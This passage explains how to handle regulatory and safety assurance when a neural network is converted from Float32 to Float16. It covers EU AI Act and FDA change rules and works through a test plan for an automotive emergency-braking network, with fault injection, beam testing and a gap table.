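The EU AI Act does not mention number formats, but it requires a new conformity assessment if a manufacturer substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A manufacturer that expects to switch to Float16 later should therefore include the conversion in the first assessment.

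*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment to the EU AI Act has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The Act applies to cars and aircraft mainly through their own sector rules.

In the United States, a manufacturer of an AI-based medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a plan for future changes when it authorises the device. The plan describes each change and the tests it must pass. If the plan covers conversion to Float16, the manufacturer can make that change without a new application.

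### A worked example for a braking network

Suppose a supplier has validated an emergency-braking network in Float32 on a data-centre GPU. The product will run the network in Float16 on an automotive processor, with ECC memory and a range check. The function is rated ASIL D, and the supplier allots 1 of the 10 FIT allowed to processor faults.

The rule of three gives rough sizes for the tests. To show that the conversion loses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, the supplier needs about 30,000 independent examples with no loss. Consecutive video frames do not count as independent. To show that the range check catches at least 99% of harmful faults, the supplier needs about 300 harmful faults, all caught. In Geissler and colleagues' Float32 tests on ResNet-50, more than half of the flips of the top exponent bit in weights changed the answer. If Float16 behaves similarly, 500 to 600 targeted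 flips would produce enough harmful faults.

The beam test is shorter than one might expect. If the processor has no critical errors, the supplier can put its rate below 1 FIT after 39 billion neutrons per square centimetre:

3 / (39 × 10^9) × 13 × 10^9 = 1 FIT

That takes about three hours at ChipIR's full intensity, or nearly five if one critical error occurs. If the measured rate is 5 FIT, the supplier can still meet its allowance by showing in closed-loop tests that at most one critical error in five leads to a hazard.

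The supplier should add the range check first, so that all these tests use the final build.

| Claim | Evidence held | Gap | Test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The converted network behaves as validated | Float32 results on labelled road scenes | No results from the Float16 build on the car's processor | Run both versions on the same scenes and count every pedestrian lost or invented, with separate totals for night, rain and partly hidden pedestrians |
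| The robustness proof still applies | A proof for the Float32 weights in exact arithmetic | No allowance for rounded weights, Float16 arithmetic or overflow | Produce a new proof that includes them, or withdraw the claim and test more scenes with close scores |
| Hardware faults rarely cause hazards | Float32 fault injections and a beam test of the data-centre GPU | Unknown harm per fault in Float16 and unknown error rate of the new processor | Put the processor in a neutron beam while it runs the final build, including difficult scenes, then run closed-loop tests with random temporary and permanent faults |
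| The protection works as measured | A range check that caught 99% of harmful faults in Float32 | Float16 errors may be small enough to stay within the normal range | Measure the bounds again in Float16, inject faults into weights and activations, and count the harmful ones that the check misses |
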